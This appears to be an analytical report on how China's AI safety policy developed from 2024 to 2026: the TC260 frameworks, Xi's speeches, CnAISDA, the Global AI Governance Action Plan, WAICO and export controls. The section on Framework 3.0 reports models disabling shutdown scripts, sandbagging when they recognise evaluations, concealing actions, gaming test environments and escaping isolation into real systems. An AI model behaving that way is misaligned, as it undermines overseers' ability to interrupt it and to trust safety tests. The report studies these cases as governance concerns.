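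TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of this as having already happened. Its preface says that AI has already shown (已显现出) a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. The summary printed with Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says the framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend, which is weaker than the Chinese. The preface leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to predict and control it, saying only that this "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕).

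The principle on loss of control now lists runaway behaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends with the exact wording of the human control clause in Xi's 2023 Initiative, but here the clause comes with some indication of what it would take to implement. The preface also repeats phrases from a July 2026 speech by Xi.

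The biggest change is in TC260's list of model flaws, which now includes behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期) as well as hallucination. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box then gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. Others exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. This last example closely matches the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thorbecke's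 column also discusses recent escapes from test environments.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. The threat to testing matters a great deal for China, whose approach to AI safety relies increasingly on it. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, passing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

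The box names no company or country and refers only to "individual models" (个别模型). This is modest evidence that the drafters are worried about the technology itself, because a government that mainly wanted to embarrass the United States could have named OpenAI. However, informed readers would have recognised some of the cases.

Another passage, on cyberattacks, comes close to what Western researchers call misalignment. In it, an agent pursuing a legitimate (正当) goal, with no malicious user involved, may independently form an intention to attack, carry out the attack and, in serious cases, cause widespread incidents without warning. The only comparable danger in the 2024 framework was a hypothetical AI that sought power.

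### Weapons, open models, grading and agents

Several other subjects changed as well, though by different amounts.

| Subject | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk, listed under ethics | A governing principle; still hypothetical | Also a model flaw, with reported examples |
| Open-source models | A way to make supply chains safer | Can spread flaws and help criminals train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards; developers can't repair every copy |
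| Grading | Grade systems; register those above a capability threshold | Three factors, five levels of risk | The same three factors, with measures matched to the grade |
| Agents | No category | No separate category | A separate category and a long appendix |

Framework 2.0 changed less on weapons than the commentary on it suggests. Framework 1.0 had already listed the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had also advised keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Sheehan and Singer count the risk among those on which 2.0 advanced, and they cite the same advice in 2.0.

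Framework 2.0 added an explanation of how this could happen. Models train on broad collections of text that may include basic weapons knowledge, and some can also look up outside documents, which could help terrorists find the knowledge they lack. Framework 2.0 calls this "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, so the phrase refers in one passage to people misusing AI and in others to AI escaping human control.

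By 2026 the general principles had broadened too. Under version 1.0, officials were to act quickly on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) to that list. It also calls for studying shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a term that does not appear in the English text of 1.0. This is a small commitment, but it makes dealing with catastrophic risks an official purpose of AI governance.

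Between 1.0 and 2.0, the frameworks' focus on open-source models shifted from their benefits toward their risks. Framework 1.0 recommended open-source AI, partly to protect China from supply disruptions, and warned only in general terms that flaws in one model could pass to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer call 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They find its proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

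Framework 3.0 criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their makers' safety rules, and open models because users may remove or bypass the safeguards and nobody can update every copy. The second criticism applies largely to Chinese companies, which have released many open models. According to the state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, although the framework isn't mandatory.

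Version 1.0 was in one respect closer to frontier regulation than version 2.0, because it proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reached a threshold, though it gave no number. Version 2.0 graded risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious". Two of the three factors concern use, so a very powerful model that its developer was still testing in-house could score low on both, even if it could already resist its operators or break into other systems.

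Agents are the main new topic in 3.0, with an appendix that takes up about nine of the Chinese text's roughly 48 pages. Wen explained that models had moved from answering questions to performing tasks, so what agents do online now has effects in the physical world. But much of the new section on agents covers ordinary cybersecurity problems, namely stolen credentials, poisoned tools and corrupted memory, in which the agent is usually the victim of an attacker. Concern about loss of control has therefore grown less than the amount of new text about agents suggests.

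The framework's stated priority stayed the same as its warnings grew stronger. Version 1.0 says to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and two years later 3.0 still makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same paragraph of 3.0 makes preventing risks the starting point and ultimate goal of governance, as 1.0 did, so a ministry can quote it in support of either innovation or risk prevention.

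The first principle of version 3.0 favours tolerance and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under controlled conditions with some room for mistakes. The preface says AI could outrun human control, and the next page puts innovation first. That order fits the argument, already common in 2023, that falling behind is itself a danger.

### How much the frameworks reveal about official thinking

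Sheehan and Singer take 2.0 seriously because they think its main audience is Chinese. They acknowledge signs of a foreign audience, including the English translation, the link to Xi's Initiative and several calls for international cooperation. But the CAC released the framework at a domestic event the week before the UN General Assembly met, and at the UN China instead presented a rather vague initiative on using AI for development. The first framework had also already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer therefore read 2.0 as a plan for China's own bureaucracy and an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks before they arrive.

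Chinese experts described the change in 2.0 more strongly. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap", from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology thought the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Jiang notes that Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website. The regulator was evidently content for readers to understand the framework this way, though the more explicit language is Wang's.

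Sheehan and Singer thought the party's focus on political content was unlikely to change, and noted that Framework 2.0 doesn't rank its nearly thirty risks. They also wrote that China's testing of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States, and that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They concluded only that the technical detail may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic language.

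Geopolitechs is more sceptical. It says the government had grown cautious about regulating AI and that academic debates had little effect on policy. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding ones. On this view, the annual framework lets the CAC keep its influence over AI without legislating. That plausibly explains why the series exists, but not why the drafters gave so much of the latest edition to models that resist shutdown, since more material on a topic like deepfakes would have preserved the CAC's influence just as well.

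Documents that follow a framework can also omit its frontier-risk content. A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, a subject on which 2.0 had proposed circuit breakers. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risk.

Another sceptical reading, from CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), is that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. The frameworks support this reading, because they pair risks with countermeasures as if every risk had one. But policymakers can believe AI is governable and still take loss of control seriously. A government that thought AI was ungovernable would have little reason to write a technical framework, and might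 try to stop development instead.

Officials admit that some of the countermeasures are missing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that would combine companies' self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The framework is voluntary, so Chinese companies don't have to bear real costs for frontier safety, but they would if regulators made such checks compulsory for the behaviour described in the box.

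### Export controls as an AI safety risk

The frameworks list American export controls among the risks of AI. In the official English version of 1.0, TC260 warns that "certain countries", clearly meaning the United States, may use technology barriers and export restrictions to hold back development and "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". This could cause a shortage of chips, software and tools.

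The complaint comes from Xi's 2023 Initiative, but TC260 made it more specific by mentioning export restrictions. TC260's translators also kept the word "maliciously", which the English version of the Initiative lacks.

The wording in 3.0 is very close to that of 1.0:

- **Who is to blame.** 3.0 refers to 个别国家, literally "individual countries", which has much the same meaning as "certain countries" in 1.0.
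- **What they do.** 3.0 names "technological monopolies and export controls" (技术垄断和出口管制), where the English of 1.0 has "technology barriers and export restrictions".
- **How certain it is.** The English of 1.0 has "may use" and "can lead to". The Chinese of 3.0 states both the conduct and the resulting risk as facts. This may be no more than a difference between the languages, since official English translations have softened such complaints before.
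- **What China could lose.** 3.0 adds services (服务) to chips, software and tools. The drafters don't specify which services, but cloud computing and access to American AI models are the obvious candidates. Washington's rule on rented chips followed two months later.

It is less clear whether the middle edition, 2.0, includes the complaint about export controls. Geopolitechs lists supply-chain security among the edition's governance measures, but neither Geopolitechs nor Sheehan and Singer mentions the complaint. Their omission is poor evidence that TC260 dropped it. If TC260 did drop the complaint in September 2025, soon after the H20 deal, and restored it a year later, that would be strong evidence that the frameworks' language reacts to such events.

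The framework classifies the supply-chain risk as "inherent" (内生) to AI, alongside software flaws and weaknesses in computing infrastructure. It attributes inherent risks to technical defects or weaknesses, but a decision by the US Commerce Department is neither. The classification seems more natural in Chinese, because the heading, 供应链安全风险, contains the same word, *anquan* (安全), as the framework's title.

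Version 3.0 also warns that chips may contain defects or backdoors, a separate risk from losing access to them. Version 1.0 had warned of backdoors in toolkits, interfaces and software platforms. The new passage names no country, but Chinese customs was by then blocking the American H200 chip.

The remedies in Framework 1.0 are mostly industrial policy. TC260 recommends sharing technology under open-source terms, developing chips and software jointly, and using a wider range of suppliers. Officials could therefore count support for China's chip industry as work on AI safety. The same document tells Chinese developers to comply with export controls when they supply models and algorithms abroad. TC260 evidently objects to other countries' controls on China but accepts export controls in principle.

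The frameworks gave more space to frontier risk between 2024 and 2026, despite American pressure. Version 1.0 treated the two subjects about equally, with one risk each out of 26, though in the official English the supply-chain complaint ran to 51 words and uncontrollable AI to 32. By 2026 the complaint was still a single sentence, while loss of control also appeared in the preface, the principles, the list of model flaws, the passage on cyberattacks and a box of examples. Length is only a crude measure of importance.

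The prefaces also attribute each revision to changes in AI itself. The preface to 2.0 cites advances "beyond expectation" in reasoning models and small open-source models. The preface to 3.0 cites longer tasks, better memory and more capable agents. The prefaces might leave out a political motive, but the additions between 2024 and 2026 closely follow what AI systems had begun to do.

After two loosenings of the controls, the complaint in 3.0 is no softer than in 1.0 and covers slightly more. The simple spiral model predicts fewer grievances after a loosening, so the deterrence model fits this result a little better, though the complaint grew by only one noun. Most of the controls also remained in force in September 2026, so the complaint was still accurate.

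Chip controls may affect Chinese safety policy through open-source models, an effect that a count of safety language would miss. Framework 1.0 recommends open-source technology as protection against disrupted supplies, and the next two editions describe how people can strip open models of their safeguards or train malicious ones. The more Chinese officials fear being cut off, the stronger their reason to keep supporting open models despite those dangers.

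## From the April 2025 Politburo session to the Global AI Governance Action Plan

Between TC260's first framework and its second, China's leaders became much more confident about AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that put Chinese developers at the global frontier. Within weeks DeepSeek's chief executive had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Washington tightened its controls on the H20 chip in April and relaxed them in July. Top Chinese leaders spoke about AI before and after both moves, so these months are a better test than the earlier cases of whether Chinese official language responds to US chip policy.

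The Carnegie Endowment's theory that Beijing regulates lightly when it feels weak and strictly when it feels strong does not clearly predict policy in this period. DeepSeek had made the leadership feel stronger, but the economy was still poor. According to the Carnegie history, this was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions.

### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

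Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office and eight days after the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule. Ding made his best-known remarks on AI in answer to a question after his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), though people often cite them as part of the speech. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) records the exchange.

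Ding compared developing AI to driving on a motorway, where nobody can accelerate confidently without control of the brakes. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that Ding wanted AI to be an "Ali Baba's cave" of treasure and not a "Pandora's box" of uncontrollable risks. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, also used the Pandora's box metaphor in March when he argued for cooperation with the United States.

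Ding compared safety to brakes that let a driver go faster, presenting it as a condition of rapid development. This differs from the argument Chinese scholars made in 2023, that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. But Ding was speaking to foreign politicians and executives, and the answer did not assign any task to a Chinese ministry. According to Geopolitechs' transcript (2025), Ding also credited openness and cooperation for China's progress, which listeners could take as a very mild comment on the diffusion rule.

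### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In February, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its backers describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people to determine what kind of organization it was.

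CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose between rival candidates in Beijing and Shanghai. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a more surprising member, because it is an industry-ministry body with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development in a group with many people worried about safety.

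The people involved in the association are among the most alarmed in China about AI risk. They include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who warned of catastrophic risk years before the association was founded. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its public advocate.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but outsiders could not establish which ministry provided it.

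The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association is blunter about frontier risk than anything Chinese ministries had published by then. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and calls for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. The Chinese version mentions the same catastrophic and existential risks but calls only for warnings (预警), leaving out the thresholds, which are the part that someone could check. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, also reverses the English order by putting "development" before "safety".

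Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. That seems right, since the organisation has a website for foreigners and no testing staff. The government's support is still a sign of willingness to cooperate, because Beijing normally prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, and this body was designed to talk to Western institutes.

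By June 2025 the US had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, which may discourage Americans from dealing with CnAISDA. Export controls can therefore reduce cooperation on safety even if Chinese officials' views do not change.

### The Politburo on risk and on chips

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. It took place during a tariff fight, eleven days after the US government told Nvidia that the H20 licence requirement would last indefinitely. American duties on many Chinese goods had reached 145%, according to AFP's *Xi says China must 'overcome' AI chip challenges* (2025).

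State media's account, translated by CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), devotes one of its six paragraphs on Xi's speech to risk. Xi said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He said officials should speed up work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

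Most of the rest is about catching up. Xi told officials to face the gaps in China's capabilities and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, so that China's AI hardware and software would be 自主可控, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". A few paragraphs later, he used the old formula about safety and reliability to say that AI itself should be "controllable". Both passages use the word 可控, but only the second may refer to human control of AI.

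Specialists disagreed about how much was new. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Scott Singer called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such a text. But they also found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics norms and in a national emergency plan revised that February, and thought the speech amplified existing policy without changing its direction. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The readout doesn't mention large language models, agents or general AI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision rather than the systems that had brought AI to the Politburo's attention.

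It is unclear whether the scientists behind CnAISDA influenced Xi. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that the readout's wording on safety resembled the association's Paris documents more than earlier party texts. But the resemblance is slight. In the excerpt that Singer and colleagues reprint, the main overlap is the reference to early warning, which could equally well have come from the older examples that Wagner and Zhou give.

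Singer also saw the influence of international safety statements in Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity. Xue Lan and other Chinese scholars had written that AI *safety* was a global public good, which is an argument for investing in safety. If Xi was borrowing the phrase, he changed its meaning by applying it to AI itself, because that supports sharing the technology with countries that lack it.

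An effect of American pressure is easier to see in the passage on chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called it a direct response to the danger of falling behind and to American policies such as the diffusion rule. Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on China, described the session as more bad news for Nvidia. The H20 decision gave officials a new reason to pursue self-reliance, which had been party policy long before April 2025.

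The simple spiral model predicts that tighter export controls will produce less language on safety and more grievance. But the readout contains more on safety than the 2018 one and no complaint about the United States. The deterrence model fits the readout better, but eleven days is very little time for an American licensing decision to make the Politburo more worried about AI. It seems more likely that Xi answered the chip controls with an order to build chips, and that the paragraph on risk had other causes.

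### What the Action Plan contains

In June, Singer and colleagues named July's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They planned to look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed.

The conference opened on 26 July with a speech by Li Qiang, and the organisers published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) the same day. The White House had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. The Chinese plan was surely begun before the American one came out, since the conference is annual and the plan has thirteen articles, though the contrast was convenient for China. Geopolitechs (2025) found that both promote innovation, infrastructure and open ecosystems. The main difference is that the American plan is about American leadership, while the Chinese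 one makes the United Nations the main channel for governing AI.

Article 10, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a "widely recognized safety governance framework", a system for testing AI by type and level of risk, and shared information about threats and emergencies. It also calls for more research spending, more interpretable models and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. A few other articles also address safety. Under article 9, public bodies should regularly assess the AI systems they use, and under article 12, countries should build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments.

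The other articles are mostly about building and spreading AI. Article 4 calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, with common standards for computing power and help for the Global South. Article 5 supports cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology. It also proposes safety guidelines for open-source developers. TC260 was about to publish its own warnings about open models at the time. Article 12 encourages leading AI countries to offer developing countries joint laboratories, training and datasets.

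| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system based on levels of risk | The same, plus regular checks in the public sector and mutual recognition of assessments |
| Emergencies | "Rapid and effective response" | Sharing of threat information and emergency response |
| Human control | AI must always remain under human control | "Controllability" as a general aim; no such clause |
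| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists and organised crime; caution with military AI | Misuse in general; nothing on terrorists or the military |
| Open source | Make AI available on open-source terms | Shared platforms, with safety guidelines and a compliance system |
| Developing countries | More say, and assistance | Infrastructure, laboratories, training and data |
| International bodies | UN discussions about a new institution | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI |
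| Export controls | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and supply-chain disruption | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |

The Action Plan contains more safety measures than the 2023 Initiative but describes their purpose in less detail. It adds information sharing, emergency response and mutual recognition. It omits the human control clause, which was the Initiative's strongest line on frontier risk, and the references to terrorists and military AI. Article 10 describes no frontier harm, and every sentence in it could apply to leaked data and unreliable chatbots.

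Word counts give the opposite impression. The official English version of the Action Plan uses "safety" eleven times and the Initiative's does not use it at all, but part of that increase comes from translators now often choosing "safety" for *anquan*.

Li said at the conference that people should control AI no matter how the technology evolves, according to the official summary that Geopolitechs translated. Geopolitechs called the emphasis on safety unprecedented for an event of this size. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, on his first visit to China, asked in a keynote how humans could avoid being overtaken by the systems they create.

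The Shanghai Consensus, a statement that Andrew Yao and other scientists released the evening before the opening, is a better comparison. The scientists wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, with outside checks, and to tell governments if a model could, for example, help a non-expert make biochemical weapons. They also wanted verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate them. None of this is in the Action Plan. By the measure Singer and colleagues set in June, top leaders did engage with safety in Shanghai, but the concrete commitments didn't follow.

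### What happened to the complaints about export controls

The foreign ministry's English text of the Initiative has four sentences that begin with "We oppose" or "We also oppose", and two of them are about obstructing other countries' AI. The Action Plan has no such sentence. Its only remaining reference to obstruction is a phrase in article 2 about technology barriers, which is not directed at anyone. It also limits its call for open technology to "non-sensitive" resources, a concession that governments may restrict the rest.

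Li was less restrained in person. Reuters (2025) reported that Li warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the obstacles. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2025) quotes Li, in Arabic, linking this exclusivity to technological monopoly and to restrictions and controls. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, noted that Li did not name the United States. The official summary omits Li's warnings, so anyone who read only the written record would wrongly conclude that Beijing had stopped complaining that day.

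The Action Plan offers only weak support for the spiral model, which predicts fewer grievances after export controls loosen. It has no grievance clause and came less than two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, but drafters probably had most of the thirteen-article text ready by then. The April readout also had no grievance clause, even though it followed a tightening, and Li complained about chips after the loosening. The change didn't last, since China resubmitted the Initiative to the UN that November with its objections intact, and TC260's 2026 framework includes export controls among the risks.

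The document's purpose better explains the softer wording. The 2023 Initiative stated a position, while the Action Plan invites other governments to join projects. Many of the governments China wanted to attract also have good relations with Washington, and they would find it easier to support joint laboratories if they did not have to condemn American export controls first.

### From Li's proposal to WAICO

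In the same speech, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members of WAICO after eight more countries joined. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. Besides Russia, the only European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States, Canada and all European Union countries are absent. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement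 in November 2026 and that the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

WAICO's council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but safety is not among the three working priorities SESEC lists. WAICO is to train people and share technology, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and support the UN's work on AI and development. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years at the founding conference.

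The magazine, citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Such an attempt is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, published on the day of Li's proposal, in which the UN is the main channel. It also differs from the Initiative, which supported discussing a new institution within the UN framework. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres more generously called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

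### Safety or influence in developing countries

The Action Plan can be read as an attempt to make AI safer or to win influence in developing countries. Those who stress safety can cite article 10, Li's remark about human control, the prominence of safety at the conference, and the timing. The Trump administration was cutting regulation that same week, so Beijing could have dropped the subject of safety without looking unusually careless.

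The case for influence is stronger, because only one of the thirteen articles is mainly about safety, and the drafters removed the clause on human control while expanding the offers of infrastructure and training. A year later, China's economic planning commission and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI that also supports this case. The measures described in the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) include more data, better access to computing power and more open-source development.

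Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar view from a sympathetic starting point. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), they wrote that safety remained the bottom line of global AI governance, but that training, access and economic use were becoming more prominent. Their list of what China has done around the Action Plan covers work with international bodies, open models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. It omits safety testing, although the report has a long chapter on AI risks, including deception and loss of control.

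Within days of the Plan's release, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, argued that when Chinese officials promise safe AI, they mean political security first. A standard the CAC released that March requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety helped to draft the standard. When Colville's group asked three Chinese chatbots about programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and praised the government's efforts instead.

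This matters for the Plan because safety rules can be a source of influence. If developing countries adopt Chinese models and recognise Chinese safety assessments, they may accept tests designed partly to protect the party. SESEC raises a related concern that WAICO, though open to everyone, could end up spreading Chinese standards because most of its members have limited technical capacity. But Colville's evidence is about domestic rules, which neither the Action Plan nor the WAICO agreement obliges anyone to adopt.

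By mid-2026 China had separate organisations for dealing with two groups of countries. CnAISDA, which has an English website and scientists who talk about human extinction, deals with countries that have AI safety institutes. WAICO offers training and technology to countries that mostly lack them. Beijing put far more diplomatic effort into WAICO, which is a fair indication of its priorities abroad but a weaker indication of what officials fear at home.

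Because Chinese officials want influence, they also have a reason to complain about American controls regardless of what the controls are. A commentary in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts a Chinese path of openness and inclusion with an American one centred on export controls, which it describes as intensifying. Washington had eased its rules on the H200 that January. The contrast is persuasive to governments that worry about being shut out of AI, whether the controls are tightening or easing.

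## What Chinese leaders and ministries said about loss of control in 2026

Xi had long said that AI should be "controllable", and his 2023 Initiative called for it to stay under human control. But until 2026, the clearest official warnings that AI could escape human control came from China's UN ambassador and a standards committee. Xi used the term "loss of control" (失控) about technology in general in January 2026, and about AI in July. In September, the heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Chinese officials criticised them within days, while publishing their own warnings about AI.

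### The January warning about future technologies

On 30 January the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), the term covers both distant technologies, such as nuclear fusion and fault-tolerant quantum computing, and those already leaving the laboratory. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), opens with China's comparative advantages and the need for a competitive edge.

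In the last of his speech's five numbered points, on governance, Xi (2026) told officials to build systems for monitoring technology, giving early warning and responding to emergencies. He told them to prepare for "new types of risk" (新型风险), listing technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

The phrase is weak evidence of concern about AI in particular, because it covers every technology on the agenda. Monitoring and warning systems had already come up at the April 2025 session, so on this subject the January session mainly added one item to a list, although few occasions carry more authority.

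China Information News (中国信息报, 2026) names the lecturer as Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy belongs to CnAISDA and, in the same month as the lecture, described China's AI safety defences as exploratory. The Politburo's lecturer in April 2025 was a computer vision specialist. The readout records only that Yu explained the subject and made suggestions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning about control came from Yu.

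The session took place seventeen days after the US published looser export terms for the H200 chip. The spiral model predicts that Chinese officials will talk more about AI safety after the US loosens export controls, but one phrase in a speech about industrial policy is too little evidence to support the model.

Xi returned to the subject in July at a national science and technology conference. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in a DigiChina forum that Xi gave AI safety more substantive attention there than before. Lu does not quote the remarks, so they show that Xi was raising the subject more often but not what he meant by it.

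### The Shanghai speech in two languages

On 17 July, Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed out in the DigiChina forum that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo sessions, which outsiders knew through summaries. This time the authorities published the whole speech. Readers can check the official English against the Chinese line by line in the bilingual text from Yunnan's foreign affairs office.

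Xi made four observations, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. Nearly everything on safety is in the observation on risk, but the term "loss of control" appears only in the closing remarks.

| Chinese | Official English | How the two compare, or where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | Xi defines neither term |
| 推动构建……风险预警、应急响应体系 | "put in place" systems for early warning and emergency response | The Chinese means "promote the building of", which promises less |
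| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Identical to the clause in the 2023 Initiative, which the 2025 Action Plan left out |
| 泛化国家安全概念 | "overstretching the national security concept" | Close to a complaint Chinese diplomats made in December 2021 |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The Chinese ties these measures to the speed of AI |

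The last of these is the most important. In Chinese, Xi uses the pattern 越是……越要 ("the more … the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control of it. The English version loses this link because it has only "with AI advancing at a staggering speed" followed by a list of duties. Xi is therefore calling for safeguards to improve faster as AI does, and he does not suggest slowing AI down.

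Xi's metaphor supports this reading. In 2023, Ambassador Zhang warned the Security Council about a runaway wild horse and asked for a stop button. Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a prized horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run fast as well as steadily, but did not mention a stop button.

Translators also made China's priorities sound more cautious than they do in Chinese. Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). Translators rendered this as China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development.

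Xi followed the sentence on human control by asking countries to jointly oppose "overstretching" national security and placing one country's security above that of others. The shift from AI to national security is easy in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The word occurs five times in the second observation, twice about AI and three times about states. The official English of that passage uses only "secure" and "security", never "safety".

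This grievance clause is mild. Xi blamed no country and did not mention export controls, chips or supply chains, all of which Chinese officials had raised in earlier texts. The mildness fits the spiral model, since Washington had loosened its rules on the H200 that January. The setting explains it equally well, because Xi was hosting foreign leaders and the UN Secretary-General, and the 2023 Initiative, also presented in front of guests, had avoided naming a culprit too.

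### What "inherent and secondary" might mean

Arcesati thought the distinction between inherent and secondary risks might show concern about flaws in the design of models and AI systems behaving unpredictably. If so, Xi was talking about something close to what Western researchers call alignment. Chinese writers who have since explained the speech do not use the terms consistently enough to confirm this.

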